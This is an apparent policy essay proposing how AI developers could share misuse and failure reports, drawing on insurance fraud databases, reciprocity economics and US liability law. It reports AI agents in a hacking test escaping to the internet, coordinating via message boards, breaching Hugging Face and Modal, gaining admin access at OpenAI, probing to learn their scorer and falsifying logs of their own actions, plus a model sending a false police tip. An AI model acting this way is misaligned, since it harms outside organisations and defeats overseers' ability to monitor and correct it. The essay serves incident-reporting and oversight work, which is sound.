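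Anthropic found criminals using API keys stolen from customers. These keys are codes that let software call a model and charge the use to an account. In one case, attackers used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic notes that such activity is attributed to the key's rightful owner. Naming the account holder in a misuse report would therefore mean accusing a victim, so the record needs separate fields for the account owner and the suspected user.

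### Reporting one's own failure

When a developer's own system misbehaves, there may be no outsider to blame. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack includes several warning signs that the company missed. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Axios then put the missed signs in the headline of *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

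OpenAI published all this after Hugging Face announced the attack, so its candour is weak evidence that a developer would report a failure nobody else had noticed. Outside investigators are under pressure too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) acknowledges that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. The investigators write that this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions.

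A developer can also be a victim of its own failure. The same agents caused an outage at OpenAI and later gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. The nearest insurance parallel would be an insurer reporting fraud by its own claims staff. The loss gives the insurer a reason to investigate, but reporting the fraud to competitors would still expose poor supervision.

### What aviation adds

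Aviation is a better guide to failure reports because it collects accounts from people involved in incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares nine safety-critical industries in the United States. It finds that few reporting systems try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because the two aims need different designs. People are unlikely to volunteer a report to an agency that might fine them for what they disclose. The paper suggests that separate systems may be necessary. For developers, this means an exchange for learning from failures should not also decide on penalties.

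Aviation also takes reports from individuals. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, flight attendants, air traffic controllers and technicians. A similar channel would have been useful at OpenAI, where some staff knew about the message board in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp its significance. Through such a channel, an engineer could report an odd event before the company had decided that it was serious.

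Several sources can also give a fuller account of the same event. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports in its database and added details to another 7 per cent. But people may report bird strikes so often partly because hardly anyone is to blame for them, and developers would probably report embarrassing failures less often.

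Confidentiality is also harder to provide. A report from one pilot among thousands can be hard to trace, but only a few companies train the most capable models. Removing OpenAI's name from an account of 1,200 agents on a message board would not hide the company for long. An exchange would therefore also need rules on what recipients may do with a report after guessing its source. The SAFE draft at least puts learning ahead of blame, according to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026).

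### One break-in or hundreds

The Hugging Face attack is a hard case for any definition of a record. On 8 July, OpenAI agents that were stuck on hacking tasks set up a message board on the server they installed software from. They found ways to reach the internet, and on 10 July one of them found 14 exposed Hugging Face user credentials. Over the next three days, the agents combined credentials with previously unknown software flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and copy four private code repositories. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

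A database could count the attack on Hugging Face in several ways. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that early accounts suggested one or two attacking agents rather than 700. The agents ran on two models and exploited two outside services. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to decide when an incident begins and ends, and whether repeated failures count once or many times.

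Counting seven hundred incidents would be misleading, because the agents worked together. METR found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. But counting only one incident would hide the separate harm to a customer of the cloud platform Modal, because the agents took over that customer's application on 9 July. In insurance, one crash can lead to a claim for a damaged car and another for an injured passenger, and the claims record lists the types of loss separately under the same date. Developers could likewise keep one record for each affected organisation and link the records under a common incident number.

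The links between records must be easy to change. Agents had used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, but OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July attack. OpenAI also set the dates for METR's investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the events in May and most of the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. If a company under investigation helps decide which events belong to an incident, others should be able to revise that decision later without losing any records.

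It is also unclear whose incident it was. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it knew only that autonomous agents had broken in, so it could reasonably have filed a misuse report against an unknown outsider, while OpenAI would have filed a failure report about its own agents. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that OpenAI had found in its investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. The credentials connected the two accounts, like the shared telephone number in the British crash-for-cash case. A pooled database might have found the match a little sooner, but not before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July.

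First impressions of who was involved can also be wrong. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face corrected its account on 30 July to make clear that the maintainers of ExploitGym, the hacking test, had played no part in OpenAI's use of it. A record should therefore state separately whose model acted, which company was running it, whose systems it affected and who filed the report, and it can leave blame to an investigation.

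### When a failed attempt is a near miss

Jacob Krell, a security executive whom Muncaster quotes, expects near misses to be the most valuable records in SAFE. He says an agent that "probes a boundary and fails" never makes the news. OpenAI's first relevant event was a near miss. On 8 May, an agent couldn't open some links it needed for its task, so it tried to trick the software server into fetching material from the internet. The attempt failed, but the agent happened to leave a file on the server. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking others for a missing file, and over time such notes grew into the first message board.

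Wei and Heim distinguish near misses, which are events, from hazards, which are dangerous conditions in a system. The flaw in the software server was a hazard, and the agent's attempt to exploit it on 8 May was an event. Whether that attempt was a near miss depends on what the agent could have done if it had succeeded. Success would have put outside systems within its reach, so it seems fair to call the attempt a near miss. A routine request that a firewall blocks is different. OpenAI's July test launched tens of thousands of agents, so a database that recorded every blocked connection would soon be useless.

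The practical test is whether the agent tried to get around a control, whatever its reason. Some cases will be doubtful, but an analyst can check the logs for an attempt without guessing the reason for it. Britain's CUE already keeps similar records of incidents that did not lead to a claim.

### Two kinds of report above one event log

These cases suggest a two-layer design. The lower layer would be an event log that records what happened but not who was at fault. In the upper layer, members would file misuse and failure reports, each linked to the events it concerns. METR has proposed something similar for failures. According to The Decoder, it wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

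| Record | What it contains | Mexican theft | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event log entry | Times, models, affected systems, and whether safeguards held | Model use and account closures at both developers | The intrusions at Hugging Face and Modal, and the earlier failed attempts |
| Misuse report | The suspected outsider and the grounds for suspicion | Identifiers that other developers could search for | Perhaps one from Hugging Face, withdrawn once it knew the source |
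| Failure report | How the company's own system behaved, and why | How the attacker got past Claude's safeguards | OpenAI's analysis of its agents and its missed warnings |

Separating misuse reports from failure reports allows different rules for each. Members could quickly search misuse reports for a known attacker, while failure reports would go first to analysts bound by confidentiality. Separate reports alone would let a developer publicise the attacker it had caught and keep quiet about the safeguard that failed. The event log would make that harder, because every entry would have to record whether the model complied, partly complied or refused. The log should also allow "unknown", as the insurers' fault codes do.

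Neutral entries still need a clear trigger. An insurance claim is a formal request for money, but a chatbot prompt usually has no formal status, and OpenAI notes that much suspicious activity, such as translating text or modifying code, could be innocent. Logging every conversation would be excessive and raise privacy problems. Better triggers would be definite events, such as a developer closing an account for harmful use or an agent trying to get around a control.

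The log must also be stored where the agents cannot alter it. METR found that the agents had researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. Records from the surrounding computer systems would provide a check on what an agent appears to have done.

Even a careful log would be less complete than a claims database. People must file a claim to get money from an insurer, whereas an agent can misbehave without anyone noticing or reporting it. Developers would therefore need to report how many agent runs they carried out and what share they monitored, alongside the events they found.

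## Why competitors contribute, and why some stay out

An event log takes work to keep, and most of the benefit of sharing it goes to other companies. A developer has usually closed a phishing group's accounts by the time it documents the group, so the record mainly protects the rivals that the group tries next. Each developer would therefore like to search everyone else's records without preparing any of its own, which economists call free riding. If every company does this, the database stays empty, even though all of them would gain from sharing.

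Insurers faced the same temptation, and most contribute anyway. Reciprocity rules, legal duties to report, industry levies and searches built into daily claims work all helped, each with a different part of the problem.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that six developers each find 100 cases of misuse a year, and that preparing one case for the database costs $2,000. Each record has a 2 per cent chance of saving any other developer who reads it $50,000, so it is worth $1,000 on average to each of them.

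The table shows what one developer gains over a year if the other five contribute. Contributing costs each developer $200,000, and the 500 records from the other five are worth $500,000 to that developer.

| | Anyone may search | Only contributors may search |
|---|---|---|
| It contributes | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| It withholds its records | $500,000 | $0 |

With open access, a company gains $200,000 more by withholding its incident reports than by contributing them. The other five competitors can make the same calculation, and if all six withhold, none of them gains anything. A reciprocity rule, which gives access only to contributors, removes the reward for withholding without changing the reward for contributing.

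The rule must also set a minimum contribution from each member. If one record were enough, a developer could spend $2,000 contributing it and then search 500 records.

### How insurers made contributing worthwhile

The American underwriting registers and Britain's CUE have used a reciprocity rule of this kind. British lenders, who pool credit records, set out a more exact version in their *Principles of Reciprocity*. A lender receives only the level of data that it supplies, so one that reports only defaults sees only other lenders' defaults. It must also supply all the data it has at that level, so it can't meet the rule by contributing a single token record.

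Some laws require insurers to report whether or not they want to search the data. Section 405 of New York's Insurance Law gives insurers 30 days to tell the state about a transaction once they conclude that it is probably fraudulent. Illinois also required insurers to file its form for fire losses. A federal law, 49 U.S.C. § 30504, requires insurers to report each month the recent-model cars they have taken over and written off as junk or salvage. Those reports go to a national database of vehicle titles, which car buyers can search through approved services. Letting buyers search without contributing does no harm, because insurers must report anyway.

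Some of these duties are easier to enforce than others. A regulator can check an insurer's reports of fires or written-off cars against the claims it paid. It is much harder to show that an insurer suspected fraud and did not report it, because suspicion is the insurer's own judgment. This is another reason to tie AI incident reports to definite events, such as closing an account for harmful use.

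The levy that funds Britain's IFB falls on the whole insurance market, so an insurer can't save money by leaving the bureau to its competitors. But paying the levy doesn't oblige an insurer to hand over a good record. The Frontier Model Forum runs on fees from its member firms, according to its *Our mission*, and paying those fees doesn't oblige a firm to hand over a good record either.

The strongest, though least visible, incentive to contribute may be that adjusters have to enter a claim in ClaimSearch to find its matches, so contributing takes almost no extra work. The search is also useful when nobody suspects fraud. In an account aimed at workers' compensation insurers, Verisk says adjusters use it to find earlier injuries to the same part of the body, which can reduce a settlement or end a benefit. All 28 state workers' compensation funds in the United States are members. Verisk also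 says the system helps insurers comply with state regulations, so a single entry can meet a legal duty and return useful information. Verisk is selling the service, but its reasons are plausible, and only some of them concern fraud.

The newer Insurance Data Network, described in Shift Technology's *United against fraud*, also relies on automation. It takes more than 100 data points from each claim, matches them across insurers and sends the results to the insurer's fraud-detection software, with no manual checks. Four of the five largest American property and casualty insurers take part. The company lists "cultural resistance to sharing" among the common hurdles, which it addresses with legal templates, support from senior executives and small pilots that show a benefit quickly.

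### When one company has most of the records

Large insurers might seem to have little reason to join a pool, since they contribute more than they receive. This problem could be serious for AI. If one developer in the illustrative example has 400 cases a year and the other five have 20 each, with the same costs and values as before, contributing costs the large developer $800,000, while the 100 records it receives are worth $100,000. It stays out even under a reciprocity rule, because losing access to those records costs it much less than contributing would.

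The five small developers can still run a pool without it. Each would pay $40,000 to prepare its records and receive 80 records from the others, for a net gain of $40,000. But the pool would lack four-fifths of the known cases. The missing 400 records would be worth $2 million to the small developers and cost $800,000 to prepare, so both sides could gain if the small developers paid for them.

| Arrangement | Large developer | Each small developer |
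|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity rule only; the large developer stays out | $0 | $40,000 |
| A law makes all six contribute | –$700,000 | $440,000 |
| All six contribute, and each small developer pays the large one $150,000 a year | $50,000 | $290,000 |
| All six contribute, and each pays $500 for every record it receives | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| All six contribute, and automation cuts the cost of a record to $200 | $20,000 | $476,000 |

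A flat fee is simple, but the companies have to renegotiate it whenever their shares of the cases change. Credits per record adjust automatically. In the example, the large developer supplies 400 records to each of five members and receives 100, so at $500 a record it earns $950,000 more than it pays, which covers its $700,000 loss. A mandate produces the same total benefit as either kind of payment, but the large developer bears the cost and has a strong incentive to do the work badly.

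Automation stands out because no company has to pay another. The large developer breaks even once its cost per record falls to $250. Automation probably helps explain why the biggest American insurers have joined exchanges in which they supply much of the data. Another reason is that a company with more customers has more chances to find a match. If the large developer's chance of benefiting from each record rose in proportion to its cases, from 2 to 8 per cent, the 100 records would be worth $400,000 to it. That is still half of what it would spend at $2,000 a record, so size alone wouldn't make joining worthwhile.

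### What rivals can do with the information

The calculation so far counts only the cost of preparing records, but a company may also lose business by sharing them. Economists have studied this mostly among lenders. In *Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (1993), Marco Pagano and Tullio Jappelli modelled banks that know their local borrowers well but know nothing about newcomers to the area. A bank that shares its records learns which newcomers are safe to lend to, but it also lets other banks identify its own good borrowers and win them over.

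The model predicts that lenders are more likely to share records when borrowers move often, the market is large and sharing costs little, and less likely when they fear competition. The benefit grows as more lenders join, so a pool can be slow to start and hard to leave once it is big. Published cases of attackers who used several AI models suggest that AI developers also get many newcomers with a history elsewhere, although nobody has measured how many.

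Lenders may even gain from giving up their information advantage. In *Endogenous Communication Among Lenders and Entrepreneurial Incentives* (1997), Jorge Padilla and Pagano model a bank that alone knows which of its borrowers are good. The bank can later overcharge the good borrowers because rivals can't tell that they deserve a better rate. Borrowers who expect this have less reason to make their businesses succeed. If the bank commits to sharing what it knows, competition limits what it can charge later, so borrowers try harder and fewer default. The bank gains overall if the benefit from fewer defaults exceeds the profit it loses to competitors.

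*Sharing Default Information as a Borrower Discipline Device* (2000), a later paper by the same two economists, shows that sharing more information is not always better. In the paper, borrowers repay more reliably when a default damages their reputation with every lender. If lenders also share details that prove a borrower is creditworthy, a default does less damage and the borrower has less reason to repay.

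In *Asymmetric Learning in Repeated Contracting* (2012), Alma Cohen studied Israeli car insurance when insurers did not exchange customers' claims records. She followed one insurer's customers through its first five years, from the mid-1990s, and compared their premiums with the cost of their claims. The insurer made more profit on customers who stayed and had few claims, because it cut their prices by less than their lower risk justified. Competitors could not see those good records, so they could not easily undercut it. Customers with bad records were more likely to leave, and a new insurer would not know their history.

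Cohen's data come from a single company and concern prices rather than fraud, but they show both sides of the incentive. An insurer without a pool keeps an advantage over its best customers but has to accept other companies' worst ones. An established insurer with many good customers might reasonably prefer to have no pool, which fits the claim by CUE's competitor that some British insurers stayed out because they feared weakening their competitive position.

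Developers should have less reason to worry that misuse reports will help their rivals. A report on a phishing group describes a customer the developer has already banned, so a rival can hardly use it to steal business. Records of ordinary accounts could show who a developer's best customers are, but misuse reports can leave them out. Failure reports are harder to trim, because explaining why an agent escaped its test may reveal how the company trains and tests its models.

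### The Forum's six members

The AI schemes that exist so far fit this picture fairly well. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement covers only six companies, all of them large. In a group this small, each member can notice if another gives nothing, but it is unclear whether they do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the details of how members implement and use the agreement as unclear, and the Forum has not published figures for each company or a minimum contribution.

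The Frontier Model Forum defends its narrow scope as a way to keep people involved. It argues that a well-defined set of risks brings together the teams working on those risks and gives them information they can act on. It also warns that sharing soon loses its value if companies fear a competitive disadvantage.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that the three developers exchange information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that copy their models. The competitors use adversarial distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers without permission. The case resembles insurance fraud because the developers are victims who lose money, and the same culprit may target all three. That may be why this is the most specific example of cooperation to have reached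 the press. It is little evidence of how willingly the developers would share their own failures.

Joining the Frontier Model Forum takes more than contributing records. In 2024, its *Membership* page listed requirements that included evidence that a company could develop or deploy frontier models at scale, public guidelines for managing their risks, support for safety research and at least three years of funding. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a developer somewhat behind the leaders could still pass that test.

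In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum announced a plan to share information with other frontier developers, but it was slow to take effect. In June, the Forum's director told a congressional subcommittee that the Forum had six members, all party to its information-sharing agreement (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). At the end of that month, the updates on the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page included no new participants.

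An insurer without access to a claims database pays for the frauds it misses. But if a small AI developer misses a phishing group because it can't search the shared incident database, most of the losses fall on the people who receive the messages. In urgent cases, a strict reciprocity rule would therefore mainly hurt those people rather than the developer that didn't contribute. A better rule would limit routine searches to contributors but let the operator warn any developer that can act on a serious, current threat.

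### Who has joined the alliance behind SAFE

SAFE, the draft exchange for failures, has many members but lacks the ones with the most to report. The Open Secure AI Alliance launched on 27 July 2026, and by 4 August it had more than 120 organisations, including BlackRock, Intel and Visa. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. There has been no public sign since then that any of them has.

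Muncaster (2026) points out in *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* that their reasons are unknown. He quotes Kevin Kirkwood, a security chief, who thinks that the main developers "need to be at the table" and that the industry needs agreed rules on liability. One possible explanation, based on the uneven example, is that a bank or a software company that uses AI agents would learn a lot from the failures of the leading models, while the leading developers would supply many of the most serious reports and learn less that is new to them. They would also expose themselves more, because the draft doesn't legally protect what they disclose.

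Other explanations are at least as likely. NVIDIA assembled the alliance, which campaigns for open models, whereas the three absent companies mainly sell access to closed ones. They don't seem to object to the other members themselves. All three signed OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, alongside several companies that helped draft SAFE, though signing a letter is much easier than filing reports.

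The alliance does include some developers. Microsoft belongs to both the alliance and the Forum, so a company can take part in both. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* also names SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI and Poolside as inaugural partners. But joining the alliance does not yet commit anyone to reporting, because SAFE was only a proposal when these companies signed up. NVIDIA's deputy security chief told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share, but that willingness won't really be tested until a member has to write up its own break-in within four business days.

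The three absent companies are planning their own body, with the proposed name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed the work in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that it would be modelled on the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers. The companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

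According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, SAFA would write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, support outside tests, and accredit auditors. The founders have not settled who may join. They expect Meta and many developers of open models to fall outside the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry fear that SAFA could become a barrier to smaller competitors. The White House had considered a joint public and private regulator, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and NVIDIA publicly opposed it.

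If both projects go ahead, the records could be split between two pools, with the leading closed models in one and most of their business users in the other. Some companies might then have to report the same data twice, as many American insurers did before ClaimSearch. If both operators accepted the same filing, companies would avoid the duplicate work even if they never agreed on a single organisation.

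Public databases let anyone search and require nobody to contribute. Wei and Heim note that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, and that such databases lack support from industry and government. They contrast this with an American directory of dam failures, which draws on federal programmes, engineers, professional bodies and private collections. The dam directory filled up despite open access, but its contributors were hardly competing with one another.

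### Worthless filings

A reciprocity rule gives companies a reason to file records, but not to make them useful. In the first example, a developer could submit 100 nearly empty records at $100 each. It would spend $10,000, keep its access to 500 real records and come out $190,000 ahead of an honest contributor. Credits per record strengthen this incentive. If five readers each brought in $500, an empty record that cost $100 to file would earn $2,500.

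The Forum worries about this from the reader's side. It warns that vague mandates can bury participants in "low-value noise", and Meserole asked Congress to favour signal over volume. The operator can respond with a minimum standard, under which a record counts towards access only if another company could act on it. For a misuse report, that might mean:

- at least one identifier or technique that other developers can look for in their own logs;
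- the dates of the activity and the model involved;
- the grounds for suspicion, and whether the model complied.

The operator would return records that fall short of the standard and check a sample of the rest against the member's evidence. It would also need to look for missing records, perhaps by comparing the number of records a member files with the number of accounts it closed for harmful use. Otherwise a developer with 100 cases could meet the standard by submitting the 20 least informative and withholding the other 80.

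A demanding standard also makes each record more expensive to produce. If the cost per record rose from $2,000 to $5,000, the six equal developers would each spend $500,000 to receive $500,000 in value, so they would gain nothing from the pool. The routine form should therefore be short and mostly automatic, with longer analysis only for serious cases.

Paying for useful matches instead of records is another way to discourage padding. If 2 per cent of an honest contributor's records lead to a useful match, paying $25,000 per match gives that contributor the same average income as paying $500 per record, while empty records earn nothing. However, a match often becomes apparent only months later, and members may argue over whose record produced it.

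None of this works as well for failure reports. An auditor can compare misuse reports with closed accounts, but a serious failure that only the developer has seen may leave no trace outside the company's own logs. A member could keep its access by reporting minor failures and omitting a serious one. Cutting off a developer that reports too little would also withhold lessons that might prevent the next break-in. It makes more sense to send those lessons to every developer and rely on legal duties to report failures that cross an observable threshold, such as an agent entering another company's network.

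The payoff is also more fragile. In the first example, contributing under a reciprocity rule leaves a developer $300,000 better off, or $3,000 for each record it files. If the expected cost of bad publicity, regulatory action or lawsuits exceeded $3,000 per record, it would be rational to stay out. That sum might comfortably cover the risk of reporting misuse, but it would barely pay for a few hours of a lawyer's time if the developer had to admit that its own agents had broken into another company.

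## Legal protection for those who report

A company that reports misuse may be sued by the outsider it accuses, while a company that reports its own failure may give the people it harmed evidence to use against it in court. American insurance law protects companies fairly well when they accuse outsiders, but less well when they report on their own conduct, because insurers seldom need to do so.

### How a report can lead to a lawsuit

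Defamation is a false statement to a third party that damages someone's reputation. An insurer that tells a competitor that a named customer stages car crashes risks liability if the claim is false, and defending a suit costs money even if the insurer wins. AI developers could easily make this kind of mistake, for example by naming the owner of a stolen API key as the attacker.

A company can also be liable for sharing true information. It commits a breach of confidence if it reveals information it had a duty to keep private. A developer's evidence of misuse often consists of a customer's prompts and files, and a business customer's contract may forbid the developer from sharing them with anyone. Privacy law gives the people named in the records further rights.

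A company's report can also be used against it if someone later sues over the incident. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. A frank report on why an agent escaped its test and which warnings the staff missed would save the other side's lawyers months of work. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warns that reporting to a national AI incident database could lead to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, the non-profit that proposed the database, replies that good reporting reduces the risk. A company in court has to show that it acted reasonably, and a record of learning from other companies' incidents is evidence of care.

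Both could be right about different companies. A developer that read a warning and fixed the flaw could use its records as a defense in court, but one that read the warning and did nothing would be in a worse position there than if it had never joined.

### Good-faith immunity for insurers

Good-faith immunity protects people from lawsuits over information they share, unless they acted with malice or knew the information was false. Each US state writes its own insurance law, but states can copy the *Insurance Fraud Prevention Model Act* (2003) from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' organisation. The act absorbed a separate model immunity act that the NAIC adopted in 1983.

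Under the model, anyone in the insurance business who knows or reasonably believes that somebody is committing insurance fraud must tell the state's insurance commissioner, and anyone else may do so. The law also blocks civil suits over the information they provide. Without that protection, an insurer could be sued for defamation over a report the law requires it to make.

Two state laws show how the wording can vary. One is a section of the Michigan Legislature's *The Insurance Code of 1956*, and the other is a law from New Hampshire's legislature, the General Court.

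| | Who gets immunity | Recipients that count | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC model | Anyone who provides information about suspected, expected or completed fraud | The commissioner, police and regulators, NAIC, and people who work on preventing and detecting insurance fraud | Actual malice, which the person suing must specifically allege |
| Michigan | Anyone acting without malice who files a report, or who requests or provides information | The state insurance bureau, NAIC, government anti-fraud agencies and "any other organization" | Malice, or knowing that the report is false on a material point |
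| New Hampshire | Anyone who files a report or provides information | The commissioner, police, NAIC, government anti-fraud agencies and insurers authorised in the state | Actual malice, which the person suing must prove |

The National Council of Insurance Legislators' model act defines actual malice as knowing that information is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is (NCOIL, 2025), so the term has little to do with spite. An insurer that makes an honest mistake keeps its immunity, even if it was somewhat careless. Developers would need the same protection, because a misuse report often rests on clues such as a shared email address, and the attacker may move to another model before the developer can be certain.

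The laws differ more in the recipients they list than in their tests for malice. An insurer that sends its suspicions to NICB, a private body, seems protected under Michigan's wording and under the NAIC model. New Hampshire's clause mentions other insurers but no private fraud bureau. A law for AI would also have to specify which recipients are covered, because a report to a shared database goes first to the operator's analysts, then to other developers, and perhaps to a cloud company that has to shut down a server. All of them need immunity, including when they pass the report on. The insurance laws already provide some of this protection by covering information that a person receives from a listed body as well as information sent to one.

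### An airline that kept its immunity and a bank that did not

Federal laws give airlines and banks similar protection, and two cases from outside insurance show how courts can apply it.

In *Air Wisconsin Airlines v. Hoeper* (2014), an airline told federal security officials that a pilot was unstable, might be armed, and had lost his job that day. The airline had not yet dismissed him. He sued for defamation, and a Colorado jury awarded him more than a million dollars. The US Supreme Court reversed. The airline had immunity except for knowing or reckless falsehoods, an exception much like the actual malice rule, and the court held that this exception applied only to materially false statements. The airline kept its immunity because the officials would have responded the same way to a fully accurate message.

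In *Lopez v. First Union National Bank* (1997), a customer alleged that her bank had let federal agents see her electronic transfers because they asked orally. Federal law protects banks that disclose possible crimes, but the appeals court held that a bank must first suspect in good faith that somebody has broken the law, and it let that part of her claim go ahead. Another federal appeals court later held that the same law does not require good faith, so a bank's protection could depend on where the customer sued.

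Under the reasoning in the airline case, a developer would probably keep its immunity if an urgent warning contained a small error, such as a slightly wrong date for an attack. The bank case is a reason not to hand over whole files of customer accounts on the chance that they contain evidence of misuse. A misuse report should concern a particular account and state the grounds for suspicion, which would also make it more useful to other developers.

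### The cybersecurity law of 2015

AI developers can already use the federal Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which allows companies to share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with one another or with the government for a cybersecurity purpose. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), courts must promptly dismiss a suit against a private company for sharing or receiving an indicator in accordance with the Act. Because the immunity depends on following the Act's rules rather than on the company's state of mind, a company can more easily judge in advance whether it is protected.

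The Act also helps companies that are reluctant to receive warnings because they might then have to act on them. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the same provision creates no legal duty to share information, warn others or act on what a company receives, though someone could still sue on other grounds.

Competing companies are also exempt from antitrust law when they exchange indicators or help one another prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat, as long as they do so for a cybersecurity purpose. Price-fixing and similar collusion remain illegal.

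According to the U.S. Code, the Act leaves contracts and trade secret rights in force. A developer that has promised a business customer confidentiality therefore probably cannot rely on the Act to break that promise. It would do better to include an exception for threat sharing in its standard terms. The Act also does not authorize federal agencies to demand information or to make their own sharing conditional on what a company contributes. A federal exchange therefore could not use the Act to impose a reciprocity rule like the insurers', but a private one could adopt such a rule by contract.

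These protections depend on a law that Congress keeps renewing for short periods and that has already lapsed a handful of times in two years. A statute approved on 2 September 2026 set the Act's current expiry date of 11 December (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). On 8 December, the House introduced a bill that would fund the government until 19 March and extend the Act, but Congress had not yet passed it at that point (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, 2026).

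Banks, utilities and other industries want the liability protections to run until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee in charge and wants any long renewal to include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). He is about to lose the chair, so a longer renewal may become easier in 2027. The Act still protects information that companies shared before a lapse, but they share anything new during one at their own risk, which makes it hard for a developer to plan a permanent reporting system around the Act.

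### Three AI cases under the 2015 Act

The Act covers only information that fits its terms, which the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) sets out. A cyber threat indicator is information necessary to describe or identify certain things, including:

- a security vulnerability, or a method of exploiting one;
- a method of defeating a security control;
- the actual or potential harm from an incident;
- other attributes of a cybersecurity threat, if no other law forbids disclosing them.

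A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its information. An action that only violates consumer terms of service does not count.

Some attacks on a model clearly fit, such as breaking into a developer's servers to steal model weights, which is an ordinary cyberattack, or secretly corrupting stored training data, which harms the integrity of information. Jailbreaks are harder to classify because the Code defines a security control as something that protects an information system or its information. A safeguard that stops a model from revealing another customer's files meets this definition, but one that stops it from explaining how to make nerve gas protects people rather than the system. A method of getting around the second safeguard therefore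 might not be an indicator. A lone user who has broken only the consumer terms of service also falls outside the definition of a threat.

A request for help with a biological weapon is mostly outside the Act because the user is not trying to harm a computer system, though the request may well be a crime. If the user tried a jailbreak, the Act might protect the developer for sharing the technique. Protection would be much less certain for reporting who the user was and which pathogen they asked about, which are the details another developer would most urgently need.

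The Act's definition of a threat may cover an agent's own misbehaviour, because it refers to an action and does not require a human attacker. Under the Act, OpenAI could probably have shared the software flaws that its agents exploited at Hugging Face and a description of what the agents copied. But other developers also need to learn how OpenAI ran its tests, including which seemingly impossible tasks accompanied the misbehaviour and which alerts staff misjudged, and much of this information does not obviously describe a threat or a vulnerability. The Act helps even less when an agent harms no computer system, as when an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

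Congress could broaden the cybersecurity definitions to cover all three cases, but a separate definition for AI records would be clearer. The new definition could list the misuse and failure reports that the shared database accepts, so a developer would not have to decide whether a conversation about a virus counts as a computer security matter.

### Immunity, evidence and liability for the event

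Even a perfect definition would give developers only one kind of protection. People who ask for "legal protection" for reporters may mean any of three things:

- **Immunity for sharing** blocks a suit over passing on the information, such as a defamation claim by a wrongly accused customer.
- **An evidence bar** keeps the report out of a suit over the incident it describes.
- **Relief from liability** reduces or removes the company's legal responsibility for the incident.

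Insurance fraud laws mainly provide immunity for sharing information. The NAIC model also contains an evidence bar for reports that insurers must send to the state insurance department. Private parties cannot subpoena the department's copies, use them in a civil suit, or make department staff testify about them, but the commissioner may use them in official legal action. The bar does not cover reports an insurer sends only to a competitor or a private fraud bureau. The model offers no relief from liability for the fraud itself, but insurers have little need for it because they are the victims.

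Immunity for sharing information does little for a developer that reports its own failure, because criticising itself doesn't defame anyone. The developer will care much more about whether victims can use its analysis as evidence in court.

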